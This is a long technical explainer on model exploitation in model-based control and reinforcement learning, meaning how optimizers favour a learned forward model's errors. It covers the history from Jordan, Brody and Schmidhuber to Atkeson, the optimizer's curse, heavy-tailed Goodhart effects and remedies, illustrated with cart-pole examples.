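# How Controllers Exploit the Errors of Learned Forward Models

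## What does it mean for a controller to exploit a learned model's errors?

Model exploitation is a failure in control engineering and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward which actions to take. It can occur whenever an optimization procedure tunes a controller against a learned model instead of the real system. Some of the model's errors make a bad course of action look good. The optimization favours that course of action, and the controller then does worse in reality than the model predicted. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze whose learned model lets an agent pass through walls. One predicted path reaches the goal in three steps by clipping through a wall, while the path around the walls takes seven. Engineers have trained controllers against learned models since the late 1980s, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*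 (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, traces "model exploitation" as a set phrase to work published in 2018 and 2019.

The standard small example is a pole on a cart. The pole's lower end is hinged to the cart, which runs on a short track, and the controller can keep the pole up only by pushing the cart left or right. The state is the four numbers that describe the situation at any instant: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. The push is the action. The cart, pole and track are the environment, which control engineers call the plant. An attempt ends when the pole tips past a critical angle or the cart reaches the end of the track. In *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* (1989), the only teaching information Jordan and Jacobs gave their learning system was a signal that one of these had happened.

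A controller, or policy, is the function that chooses a push for each state. It might be a rule of thumb (push towards the side the pole leans) or a neural network with adjustable weights. A forward model is a learned function that takes the current state and a push and predicts the next state, and sometimes the reward. Control papers of the 1990s called it an emulator, and machine-learning papers now call it a world model.

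Given its own prediction and the next push, the model predicts the state two steps ahead. Repeating this produces a rollout, which is a simulated run of the cart. Every step after the first starts from a slightly wrong state, so the error tends to grow. This is called compounding error. The horizon is the number of steps over which the optimization counts reward. When a task has no fixed end, researchers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by g^t, where the discount factor g is between 0 and 1, and treat 1/(1 − g) as the effective horizon. This is 10 steps at g = 0.9 and 100 steps at g = 0.99.

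A planner doesn't need a trained controller. At each step it tries many sequences of pushes in the model, picks the one with the best predicted result, applies its first push to the real cart, and repeats this from the resulting state.

### Training a controller through a frozen model

If the controller is a neural network and the pole falls, improving the network by gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in each push would have changed the outcome. Back-propagation computes such derivatives for neural networks. It cannot run through a physical cart, but it can run through a neural network that imitates one, and the two-stage scheme of the late 1980s relies on such a network.

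In the first stage, the engineer applies random pushes, records each state, push and next state, and trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and push, minimizing the squared prediction error. In the second stage, the engineer freezes the network's weights and connects the controller to it. The controller chooses a push, the model predicts the next state, the controller uses that prediction to choose the next push, and this repeats until the horizon. A cost (the negative of the return) measures how far the result is from the desired one. Back-propagation carries the gradient of this cost back through the whole chain, but only the controller's weights change.

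Write u for the push, w for the controller's weights, z for the outcome and z* for the desired outcome. With a cost J = ½(z* − z)², the chain rule gives

dJ/dw = −(z* − z) · (∂z/∂u) · (∂u/∂w)

The engineer can compute the first factor from the outcome and the last from the controller. The middle factor is the environment's response to a change in the push. Nobody knows this response, so the engineer uses the forward model's derivative in its place. Every change to the controller therefore depends on that derivative.

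In *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (1990), Nguyen and Widrow fitted an emulator to a simulated trailer truck under random steering, then trained a controller through the emulator. After about 20,000 attempts, the controller could back the truck up to a loading dock from starting positions outside its training. In *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (1991), Jordan and Rumelhart made the general case for what Jordan called forward modelling. They argued that a learned internal model lets ordinary supervised learning work even when an unknown system lies between the actions and the desired outcomes.

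Brody, in *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models* (1991), applied the scheme to balancing a pole on a cart. He fitted a next-state network to 200 seconds of simulated motion, froze it, and trained the controller through it, along with another network that predicted failure. Eight of his eleven controllers learned to balance the pole, most of them within 100 to 300 failures. Jordan and Jacobs used a single network that predicted how soon failure would come, with no next-state model. Because the time to failure depends on the controller, the network had to keep learning as the controller changed. By Brody's count, their method needed 5,000 to 30,000 failures to reach similar balancing times, so a frozen next-state model looks attractive.

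These schemes differ in how much they rely on the model. Nguyen and Widrow measured the final docking error using the truck's equations of motion and used the emulator only to pass derivatives back to the controller. A bad emulator could have sent their controller in a wrong direction, but the measured error would have stayed high. Current methods often rely on the model more. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes state-of-the-art methods as training on rollouts that a learned dynamics model generates and a learned reward model scores, without querying the environment while the controller updates. The score can then be wrong, and nothing corrects it until the controller runs on the real system.

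Back-propagation through rollouts is only one way to use a forward model. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) lists three others: planning, using rollouts to improve estimates of future reward, and using them as extra training data for a model-free learner. All four push an optimizer toward whatever the model overrates.

### A gap between returns, or a wrong ranking

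A controller's predicted return is the total reward it earns according to the model, and its true return is the total it earns in the environment. If the controller earns one point for each step the pole stays up, each return is the number of steps the pole stays up over a horizon of 200.

One definition of exploitation looks at the gap between these two numbers after optimization. Frauenknecht and colleagues give the usual formal version. With π for a controller, J(π) for its true return and Ĵ(π) for its predicted return, they write

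J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − C

so that the controller can earn up to C less in the environment than the model predicts. Keeping C small limits the damage. The inequality as it stands could describe any controller, including one that somebody wrote by hand. An overestimate becomes exploitation through selection, when the optimizer has settled on this controller because its predicted return was high.

The gap between predicted and actual returns is easy to measure when the environment is available for testing. *Dream-MPC* (2026), a paper on planning inside a learned model, measures it on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. The two returns differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each, which *Dream-MPC* interprets as a sign that the controller may not exploit the model. It suggests that the short prediction horizon is the probable reason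 and that replanning at every step may also help. The test covers only one task, and *Dream-MPC* acknowledges that models of other environments might be less accurate.

The other definition depends only on the order of the returns, not their size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Definition 1) calls two transition models exploitable if some controller A has a higher return than some controller B under one model and a lower return under the other. When the two are the learned model and the environment, this means that, for some pair of controllers, the one with the higher return in the model has the lower return in the environment. The definition is relative to a task, which fixes the reward and the discount factor, and to the set of controllers being compared.

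The two definitions can give different answers in the pole example. Controller A makes small corrections near the middle of the track. Controller B keeps the pole up by accelerating steadily to one side, with the pole leaning into the acceleration, so the cart soon hits the end of the track. If the engineer collected data only near the middle, the data don't include the end of the track, and a model fitted to them may well predict that the cart rolls on forever. The returns below are invented and measured in steps out of 200. The optimizer picks whichever controller has the higher return.

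| | Return of A | Return of B | Pick | Predicted minus true return of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 150 | 40 | A | |
| Model 1, too generous to both | 190 | 90 | A | 40 |
| Model 2, no end to the track | 150 | 200 | B | 160 |
| Model 3, too harsh on A | 30 | 40 | B | 0 |

Model 1 has a gap but no inversion. Its predictions are 40 or 50 steps too high, but it correctly ranks A first, so the engineer gets the right controller. Model 2 has both an inversion and a large gap. The optimizer picks B for a predicted 200 steps, and B fails after 40, where A would have lasted 150. Model 3 also leads the optimizer to pick B, so it loses as much true return as Model 2. However, its prediction for B is perfect, so comparing predicted and actual returns for the chosen controller would reveal no error.

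The ordinary sense of "exploit" fits Model 2 best, because optimization there raises predicted return by means of an error while true return drops. In Model 3, the error drove the optimizer away from a good controller without inflating the bad one's score. Definition 1 counts both cases because it doesn't mention an optimizer. It would also count an inversion between two very poor controllers that no training run would produce. To deal with trivial cases, the same paper offers a graded version, in which predicted and true return must favour opposite controllers, each by more than a tolerance ε. By that measure, Model 2 is exploitable for any tolerance below 50 steps, and Model 3 only below 10. The definition copies an earlier one for reward hacking (optimization that scores well on a stated reward while doing worse on the intended one), and the paper proves theorems that cover both exploitation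 and reward hacking.

A small model error can reverse the ranking of two controllers. The paper contains a task with two states, which one can read as "upright" and "fallen". Each step upright earns 1, and a fallen pole stays down. In the environment, one action never topples the pole and the other topples it with probability δ at each step. The model swaps the two actions. With discount factor g, always taking the safe action earns 1/(1 − g) = h, and always taking the risky one earns h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). If δ = 0.01, no predicted probability is off by more than one percentage point. Yet at g = 0.99 the safe controller earns 100 in the environment and the risky one about 50, while the model predicts the reverse. At g = 0.9 the ranking is still reversed, but the returns are 10 and about 9.2, a difference few engineers would care about.

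### Inaccuracy and curiosity

A learned model's errors can cause harm even without optimization. If an engineer writes a controller by hand and uses the model to predict how long it will keep a pole up, a slight error in the modeled weight of the pole will make the prediction too high or too low. Optimization compares many controllers and keeps those with high predictions, so it favors controllers that the model overrates. To check whether training has exploited the model's errors, one can measure the gap between predicted and actual balancing time for a controller that has had no contact with the model, and again after training the controller against it. If the model overrates the controller by 40 steps both times, there is no sign that training exploited anything.

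Writers on the subject do not always distinguish exploitation from plain inaccuracy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, says in one sentence that model errors can lead an agent to suboptimal policies, or that the agent can exploit them for high reward and possibly fail catastrophically. Bhamidipaty and colleagues go further and extend the term from agents that pass through walls to deployed systems that act on wrong dynamics. Their example is a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath its chassis and drove on, dragging the person along. Their account doesn't suggest that an inflated predicted return led an optimizer to this error, so it reads more naturally as plain inaccuracy, though applying either definition above would require knowing what the car's planner was comparing.

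Brody found that Jordan and Jacobs's failure-predicting network could be right about the outcome of the current action but wrong about how the outcome would change if the action changed. The controller followed the wrong slope, the network adjusted to be right at the new action, and this repeated until the slope was zero and learning stopped far from the best action. This case is harder to classify as exploitation because the network's prediction at that point was accurate, even though an error in the model had determined where the controller ended up.

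Curiosity methods also steer a controller towards a model's errors, but they do so deliberately, by rewarding it for reaching states that the model predicts badly. Older algorithms such as E³ and R-Max, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites for their optimism under uncertainty, likewise drive exploration towards uncertain regions. The controller has to visit those states in the environment to collect data, and the model can then learn from that data. An exploiting controller, however, can earn its inflated return entirely inside the model, so the error can remain until somebody runs the controller on a real cart.

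## Why does optimization find a model's errors, and when does it not?

An optimizer that works inside a forward model can compare pushes only by their predicted returns, so it can't tell a good push from one the model overrates. Suppose a controller must choose among 100 equally good pushes, each with a true return of 0. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its prediction for any one push is right on average. But the controller picks the push with the highest prediction, which is the one with the largest positive error, and that error averages about 2.5.

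*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula for averages of this kind. For the largest of n draws it reduces to

E = n ∫ x · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. The power n − 1 is there because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below the largest. The formula gives about 1.5 for 10 pushes, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. Growth is slow, roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of n, so a planner that compares ten times as many sequences overrates its pick by only a little more.

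The controller loses nothing in this example, since any other push would have earned the same, but it earns 2.5 less than the model predicts. Choosing matters only when the pushes differ, so suppose the true returns also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of the errors. The predictions, each a true return plus an error, then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. True returns and errors contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of a high prediction comes from the true return, and the chosen push earns about 1.8.

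| Number of pushes | Predicted return of the pick | True return of the pick | True return of the best push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

More search widens the gap between predicted and true return, but it also raises the true return. A random push would have an average return of 0, so even this rather poor model is well worth using. How much it helps depends on the size of its errors. If the errors have standard deviation σ and true returns still have standard deviation 1, then on average a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of a high predicted return is real. With σ = 0.5, the push with the highest prediction out of 100 has a predicted return of 2.8 and a true return of 2.2. With σ = 2, the predicted return is 5.6 and the true return is 1.1.

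A learned model is usually less accurate where it had less data, which makes the problem worse because the optimizer tends to choose actions there. Suppose again that 100 pushes are equally good, but the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 90 of them and 2 for the other 10, which were rare in the training data. The highest prediction then belongs to one of those 10 about 95% of the time. The predictions for the rare pushes are too low as often as they are too high, but the optimizer discards the low ones. A search can therefore end up where the model is weak nearly every time, even with no information about where that is.

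### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts face the same problem when they estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who works this way should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Writing Ĵ for an estimate and J for a true value,

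Ĵ(a) − J(a) ≥ Ĵ(a) − J(b) ≥ Ĵ(b) − J(b)

The left inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the right one because a has the highest estimate. The expression at the far right is the error for one fixed option, and it averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The overestimate of the pick therefore averages zero or more. The proof does not require the errors to be normal, equal or independent.

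The proof requires unbiased estimates, which a neural network may not produce. A model that underestimates the return of every action by a wide margin will also underestimate the return of the action the optimizer chooses. The theorem also covers only the gap between predicted and true return. In the table above, that gap is 1.8, but the optimizer loses only 0.7 of true return by not finding the best of 100 pushes, so the gap is a poor measure of the return lost.

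The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler took three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ and gave every estimate an error with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is 0.85 at Δ = 0, 0.54 at Δ = 1 and 0.07 at Δ = 3, while the chance of picking the best option rises from one in three to 73% and then 98%. The original article reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at Δ = 1 because of a fault in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. Ben-Haim's notes still reprint the old figures, which make the curse seem to fade much faster than it does.

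The effect also weakens when the errors have a common cause. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing an oil field, all of which depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. In their worked example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks that option. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen option's estimate is right on average. A forward model that slightly underestimates gravity might likewise overrate every way of balancing the pole by a similar amount, and the optimizer would still choose the right one. Errors do harm when they differ between options. For 100 equally good pushes whose errors have a correlation of 0.75 with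 one another, the overestimate is about 1.25 standard deviations, half the 2.5 for independent errors.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst treats each estimate as noisy evidence, combines it with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, and ranks the options by the result. For the 100 pushes with varying true returns, this halves every prediction. The predicted return of the chosen push falls from 3.5 to 1.8, which matches its actual return, so the disappointment disappears. Halving every prediction doesn't change which push is chosen. The ranking changes only if some predictions are noisier than others. For example, a predicted return of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.6, while a prediction of 1.5 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.2, so the second push wins. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get these probability distributions. This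 is a hard question for a forward model, because one would have to know how wrong the network is about pushes that are missing from its data.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Normal errors are a mild case because very large ones are so rare. Suppose a push has a predicted return of 10, and true returns and errors are both normal with standard deviations of 1. The most likely explanation is a true return of 5 and an error of 5, since a single deviation of 10 is far less probable than two of 5. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. If the chance that an error exceeds x falls only as 1/x³, the most likely explanation for a prediction of 10 is one huge error and an ordinary true return. The average true return is then only about 0.3 among pushes with a predicted return of at least 10, and about 0.1 among those with at least 30, so searching harder finds pushes with higher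 predictions but lower true returns on average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on imperfect rewards, proves the general result. Let V be an option's true value and X an independent error whose tail is heavy in a technical sense and sufficiently heavier than V's. Among options with V + X ≥ t, the average of V approaches its average over all options as t grows without limit. An optimizer that selects hard enough on such a score therefore does almost no better, on average, than one that picks at random. That may be tolerable when an average option is harmless, but on the cart an average sequence of pushes drops the pole.

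The theorem assumes that errors are independent of true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that strong selection favours bad options when large errors tend to go with low true values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result with a different argument. With normal errors, the correlation between the measure and the goal falls towards zero only very slowly as optimization increases. With power-law errors, the correlation can turn negative, and in the worst case the expected value of the goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

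In control problems, errors and true values can be linked like this in many ways. A model that omits the end of the track overestimates most on runs in which the cart hits the end, and these are among the worst runs in the environment. Errors in long rollouts may also have heavy tails, because an error that is multiplied by a random factor at each step tends towards a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. All three papers assume a distribution, however, so none of this establishes that the errors of a particular learned model have heavy tails. Many returns also have a maximum, such as 200 steps for balancing a pole in a 200-step trial, so the limit in the theorem cannot literally apply. A bounded error can still do harm, though, if it is large enough to make one bad controller score higher than all the good ones.

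### Right predictions, wrong slopes

A planner goes wrong by selecting among many candidates. A controller that learns by gradient descent instead follows the derivative of the model's predicted outcome with respect to the push. That derivative can be wrong even where the prediction is right.

The problem arises when the push in the data depends entirely on the state. Suppose the real outcome is z = s + 2u, where s is the state and u is the push, and the controller that generates the data always pushes u = 0.5s. Every recorded outcome then equals 2s, so at least three models fit the data perfectly.

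| Fitted model | Prediction when u = 0.5s | Slope with respect to the push | Prediction when u = s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = s + 2u | 2s | 2 | 3s |
| z = 2s | 2s | 0 | 2s |
| z = 3s − 2u | 2s | −2 | s |

More data from this controller cannot distinguish the models. A controller trained through the bottom model would push in the wrong direction, even though that model has never made a wrong prediction. Data from a controller that pushes u = s would distinguish them, because the true outcome is then 3s.

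Jordan and Jacobs warned of this danger in 1989. Their failure-predicting network received both the state and the push, so it could make reasonable predictions with arbitrary weights on the push and produce "meaningless derivatives" for the controller. They thought back-propagation would usually avoid this because the push correlates with the outcome. To make this more likely, they used a learning rate of 0.9 on the connections from the push and 0.3 on those from the state. Eighteen of their twenty runs ended with a controller that balanced the pole, and the other two got stuck in local minima. These successes were unlikely to be luck, because only 15 of the 10,000 weight settings they tried in the region that contained their solutions balanced the pole.

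Their method was also very slow, which puzzled Brody, because following a slope should be faster than the trial-and-error search used in earlier pole-balancing systems. He traced the slowness to the redundant input. He used a drawing, based on what he had observed in his networks, to answer the objection that the network should eventually learn the slope because the controller changes during training and gives it data on many different relations between state and push. The drawing shows the real cost of each possible push in a single state, along with four successive estimates the network might make, curves A to D.

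At the start the controller uses push a. Curve A crosses the real curve there, so the network predicts the cost of a correctly, but its slope is wrong. To lower the predicted cost, the controller moves to push b. The network no longer gets data about a and now has to be right about b. The smallest change that corrects its prediction is to shift the curve until it crosses the real one at b. This gives curve B, which has much the same wrong slope, so the controller moves in the same direction again, to c and then to d. Learning eventually stops at a curve like D, which is correct at d and flat. New data correct the network's value at every stage but never its slope, so an engineer who monitored prediction error would find nothing wrong.

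Random variation in the pushes breaks the link between state and push, and Brody credits Jordan and Jacobs with solving the problem this way. But their network predicts future failures, so it must also learn to average over all the random variation still to come, which takes a long time.

Brody's own solution was to train a next-state model in advance and then freeze it. The next state depends on the current state and push but not on the controller's later actions, so the engineer can train the model on states and pushes from the whole range. State and push vary independently in such data, so the data determine the model's slope with respect to each. The failure predictor receives only the predicted next state, so it has no redundant input either. Paul Werbos had independently proposed the same arrangement, but according to Brody he had not explained why it was necessary and not merely desirable.

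Brody credited these reliable slopes with the drop from thousands of failures to a few hundred. That count excludes training the next-state model, which he considered a small addition because it took 200 seconds of simulated time, compared with about 400 for training the whole system. Three of his eleven networks never found a solution, against two of Jordan and Jacobs's twenty, but these samples are too small to show that his method fails more often. Brody also acknowledged that covering all states and actions requires either a device that can start the system anywhere or a long period of what he called "flailing", in which random pushes eventually reach every situation. Both become impractical as the number of state variables grows.

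Even full coverage does not guarantee accurate slopes everywhere. Suppose the truth is y = 2u and a network learns y = 2u + 0.01 sin(500u). Its predictions are never off by more than 0.01, so it would do well on any test of prediction accuracy. But its slope is 2 + 5 cos(500u), which ranges from −3 to 7. Gradient descent through this network can stop on one of the ripples or move in the wrong direction. The usual training objective, squared prediction error, barely penalizes such ripples, though smooth networks trained on plenty of data are less likely to have them.

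### When an imperfect model is good enough

Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) argued in *Forward Models* that a controller can learn an exact solution through an inexact model, depending on which error it tries to reduce. They distinguished the performance error, the desired outcome minus the outcome observed in the environment, from the predicted performance error, the desired outcome minus the model's prediction. In both cases the forward model supplies the slope used to adjust the controller, but only the performance error requires a real trial.

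In a small example, the real response to a push u is y = 2u, the model is ŷ = 1.5u + 0.5, and the target is 3. A push of 1.5 would reach the target. But the predicted error is zero when 1.5u + 0.5 = 3, so a controller trained to minimize it chooses u = 1.67. The real outcome is 3.33, which misses the target by 0.33. Further training inside the model won't help because the predicted error is already zero.

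The controller now tries each push for real and changes it by 0.2 × 1.5 × (3 − y), where 0.2 is the learning rate, 1.5 is the model's slope and y is the observed outcome.

| Trial | Push | Observed outcome | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 2.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 2.94 | 0.06 |

The error shrinks by 60% in each trial, and the push converges to exactly 1.5. It can't settle anywhere else, because it stops changing only when the observed error is zero. The model's slope is wrong by a quarter, but this affects only how fast the push converges. A slope of 0.75 would also lead to 1.5, with the error shrinking by 30% in each trial. If the slope is much too large, the push can overshoot by more each time, but a smaller learning rate prevents this.

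Lowering the learning rate does not fix a slope of the wrong sign; it only makes the error grow more slowly. The model ŷ = 2.5 − 0.5u is also exactly right at u = 1, where it predicts 2. With the same rule and a slope of −0.5, the push goes from 1 to 0.9 to 0.78, and the observed error grows from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44. The engineer would notice this growth. But a controller that reduced the predicted error through the same model would settle at u = −1, where the predicted outcome is 3 and the real one is −2, so the predicted error would be zero. When there are many actions to adjust at once, the change suggested by the model must make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the change that would reduce the real error fastest. Small enough steps then always reduce the real error.

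Jordan and Rumelhart's argument therefore covers errors in the model's values and in the size of its slopes, but not Brody's case. In that case, the model's prediction at the current push is accurate, so the observed and predicted errors are the same, and switching from one to the other changes nothing. But the model's slope is arbitrary and may be zero or negative. Nguyen and Widrow also relied on a measured error, but they had trained their emulator on random steering, so its slopes at least came from data in which the steering varied independently of the truck's position.

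Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006), in *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the same idea into an algorithm for whole sequences of actions. The algorithm runs the controller in the real system and records every state and action. It then adds a correction to the model at each time step, equal to the observed next state minus the predicted one, so that the model reproduces the recorded run exactly. It uses the corrected model to work out which small change to the controller would improve the result, tests steps of different sizes in the real system, and repeats from the improved controller. The states thus come from real trials, and the model contributes only its derivatives. Using real states matters more for a sequence than for a single push, because in an ordinary rollout the predicted states drift from the real ones, and the model's derivatives are then taken at states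 the system never reaches.

In the single-push example, the model ŷ = 1.5u + 0.5 is already right at u = 1, so it needs no correction there. Solving for the target gives u = 1.67, as before, but the real outcome is 3.33 where the model predicts 3. Adding the difference to the model gives ŷ = 1.5u + 0.83, and solving again gives u = 1.44, which produces 2.89. The next correction gives u = 1.52 and an outcome of 3.04. Each trial cuts the miss by two thirds and reverses its sign. If the model's slope were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the same procedure would overshoot by more on each trial and diverge. It is therefore safer to choose the step size by testing it in the real system than to take the full step computed from the model.

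Abbeel and colleagues proved that the algorithm comes close to the best performance in the real system even with an approximate model. In their experiments, a crude model and a few real trials were enough. But the corrections apply only near the run that produced them, so the method improves an existing controller and will not find a very different and better one. They also work only if the next run goes much like the last, which a strong, unpredictable wind would prevent. The most important limitation is that every round needs at least one real trial, so a controller updated thousands of times on predicted rollouts between real trials has no such check on those updates.

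## Who reported the problem first, and what did they see?

Different researchers reported different parts of the problem. Jordan and Jacobs warned in 1989 that a learned model could give a controller meaningless derivatives. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber listed three ways in which a model and a controller that learn together can go wrong. Both warnings concerned neural networks that pass gradients to a controller, and neither implied that optimization favors some errors over others. Atkeson made that stronger claim in 1997, writing in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that planning "seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost". His planner was for a robot arm, and its model was not a neural network.

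### A model and a controller that learn together

In many tasks the controller's current input lacks information it needs. For example, a controller that sees a pole's angle but not its speed can't tell whether the pole is rising or falling. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* addressed such tasks with two recurrent networks, a controller and a forward model. A recurrent network feeds its earlier activity back into itself, which gives it a short-term memory. Some of the controller's inputs are "pain" and "pleasure" units, which encode the reward and each have a fixed desired value, such as zero for pain. The forward model learns to predict all of the controller's next inputs, including pain and pleasure.

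Each network has its own error to minimize:

Model: the sum over all times t and inputs i of (y_i(t) − ŷ_i(t))²

Controller: the sum over all times t and reward units j of (c_j − r_j(t))²

Here y_i is an actual input, ŷ_i is the model's prediction of it, r_j is the actual value of a pain or pleasure unit, and c_j is its desired value. The controller's error is therefore based on the actual pain values received from the environment. As in Nguyen and Widrow's truck scheme, the model supplies only the derivatives, so the controller can't improve its score by finding an action that the model wrongly predicts to be painless.

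Schmidhuber described two ways to train the model and controller. The usual, sequential way is to train the model on random actions, then freeze it and train the controller. In the parallel version, both networks change their weights at every time step, which lets the model learn mainly about situations the controller meets and adapt to a changing environment. Schmidhuber also listed three dangers of the parallel version.

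One problem is that an imperfect model can give the controller wrong gradients. Schmidhuber argued against worrying too much about this, because if training always brought the model's prediction error to zero, the controller would in time follow the gradient of a perfect model of the visible parts of the world. He conceded that training can get stuck in a local minimum, for which he had no remedy, but he cited Jordan's point that a controller can improve through an imperfect model. He also wrote in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990) that wrong gradients "should not be serious, as long as the model continues to improve". The weak step in his argument is the assumption that zero prediction error gives a correct gradient, as Brody's analysis showed a year later.

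The model can also forget. As the controller changes, it moves into new situations, and the model adjusts its weights to fit them, which may overwrite what it learned about the old ones. On the cart, a controller that has learned to keep the pole nearly upright produces data only about nearly upright poles, so the model can become inaccurate at large angles. If something then knocks the pole sideways, the controller gets bad gradients when it needs good ones to recover.

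The last danger is deadlock, in which the controller reaches a local minimum of its error according to the current, imperfect model and keeps repeating the same action. The model then gets no data about the alternatives and never learns that one of them is better. Schmidhuber stressed that this can happen even if the model's predictions are perfect for every action the controller takes. In the companion paper he described a controller stuck performing "the same silly actions all the time".

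A simplified case shows how deadlock differs from exploitation. Suppose the controller chooses between a gentle push and a hard one, and picks the one with less predicted pain. In deadlock, the model correctly predicts that the gentle push causes 0.4 units of pain, but predicts 0.7 for the hard push, which causes only 0.1. The controller keeps choosing the gentle push, so the model never corrects its error about the hard one. In exploitation, the error is reversed, and the model predicts 0.1 for a hard push that causes 0.7. The controller tries the hard push, the model corrects its prediction, and the controller goes back to the gentle push.

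When the model and controller learn together, errors that make an action look better than it is tend to get corrected, because the controller tries the action. Errors that make a good action look bad can last forever. These errors cause deadlock, and they resemble the error in the pole-balancing model that underrated the better of two controllers. A frozen model does not correct either kind of error.

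In the companion paper, Schmidhuber called the sequential version "a safer way". It is safer against deadlock, because the model has already seen random examples of the alternatives by the time the controller starts to learn. But it does not protect against exploitation, because nothing the controller does later can change the model. His own objection to the sequential version was that it lacked the character of on-line learning and would fail as soon as the environment changed significantly. For the parallel version, he proposed random variation in the controller's actions and a curiosity reward.

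In one extension in the same paper, the network does the scoring. The model's pain outputs learn to predict the discounted sum of all future pain, using as their target the next pain actually felt plus g times the next prediction. The controller then learns to reduce these predictions instead of measured pain. It therefore favors actions whose future pain the network underestimates, which is exploitation in the modern sense. Schmidhuber did not include this among the dangers he listed. But the network keeps learning from real experience, so an underestimate should not last long once the controller acts on it.

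### The experiments of 1990

Two students, Josef Hochreiter and Klaus Bergner, ran the experiments for Schmidhuber's paper. In one, a controller had to learn to behave like a flip-flop, a circuit that stays in one of two states until an input switches it. This required memory, and the controller's only guidance was a pain signal whenever its output was wrong. With three units in the controller and four in the model, 20 of 30 runs of the parallel version reached an acceptable solution in fewer than a million time steps.

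Schmidhuber pointed out that the same task takes much less time when a teacher supplies the correct outputs, because the system is then given its gradient and does not have to discover it. He did not explain why ten runs did not reach the target. Deadlock or an ordinary local minimum could have stopped them, or they may have needed more time. The result shows that the parallel version can work, but it gives little evidence of how often any of the three dangers occurs.

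The pole experiment bears more directly on model error. The controller received the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. It never learned to balance the pole indefinitely. It did best with what Schmidhuber called a "perfect model", which replaced the learned network with the known equations of the cart and pole. Before learning, the pole stayed up for about 25 time steps on average. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps, and more than 3,000 from favourable starting positions.

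The controller did better with exact equations than with a learned network on the same task, but this comparison doesn't measure how much damage model error did. Schmidhuber gave no balancing times for the learned network, so the size of the difference is unknown. The exact equations also have an advantage besides accuracy, because they give the controller correct derivatives from the first trial, while a learned model has to be trained first. Even with exact equations, the controller eventually dropped the pole, so some of the difficulty had nothing to do with the model.

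A third experiment used the extension in which the network predicts future pain, on a version of the task that included the speeds. The network had four pain outputs, two for bumping into either end of the track and two for the pole falling to either side. All five runs reached an attempt of over 30,000 steps within 750 failures. An earlier system by Charles Anderson failed more than 7,000 times before its longest attempt, which lasted about 29,000 steps. So the design that seemed most open to exploitation did very well, at least when its predictions were constantly checked against real failures.

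Schmidhuber came closer to a general warning in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). He complained that earlier systems, including those of Werbos and Jordan, did not model how reliable their own predictions were. If the controller's training assumes a correct model, he wrote, "unexpected results may be obtained". Control engineers call this assumption certainty equivalence. Schmidhuber was thinking mainly of environments that are partly random, and he did not say which way the unexpected results would go. He added a second module that learned to estimate how wrong the model's predictions would be. He used it to direct exploration towards places where the model could still improve, not to keep the controller away from actions the model might be wrong about.

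### Atkeson's pendulum

Atkeson, a roboticist, encountered the problem while teaching a hydraulic arm with seven joints to swing up a pendulum and balance it upright. The pendulum hung from an axis in the robot's hand, and the robot had to move its hand to swing the pendulum up. The robot first used a pair of cameras to watch a person do this, then copied the path of the person's hand. The pendulum didn't get even halfway up, because the dynamics of the task differ for a person and a robot.

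The robot therefore needed a model of its own pendulum. Atkeson used locally weighted regression, which stores every observation and makes each prediction by fitting a simple model to the stored observations closest to the query. This method is called nonparametric because it does not assume a particular equation for the pendulum's motion. A parametric model would start from the physics of a pendulum and estimate a few unknown constants, such as its friction.

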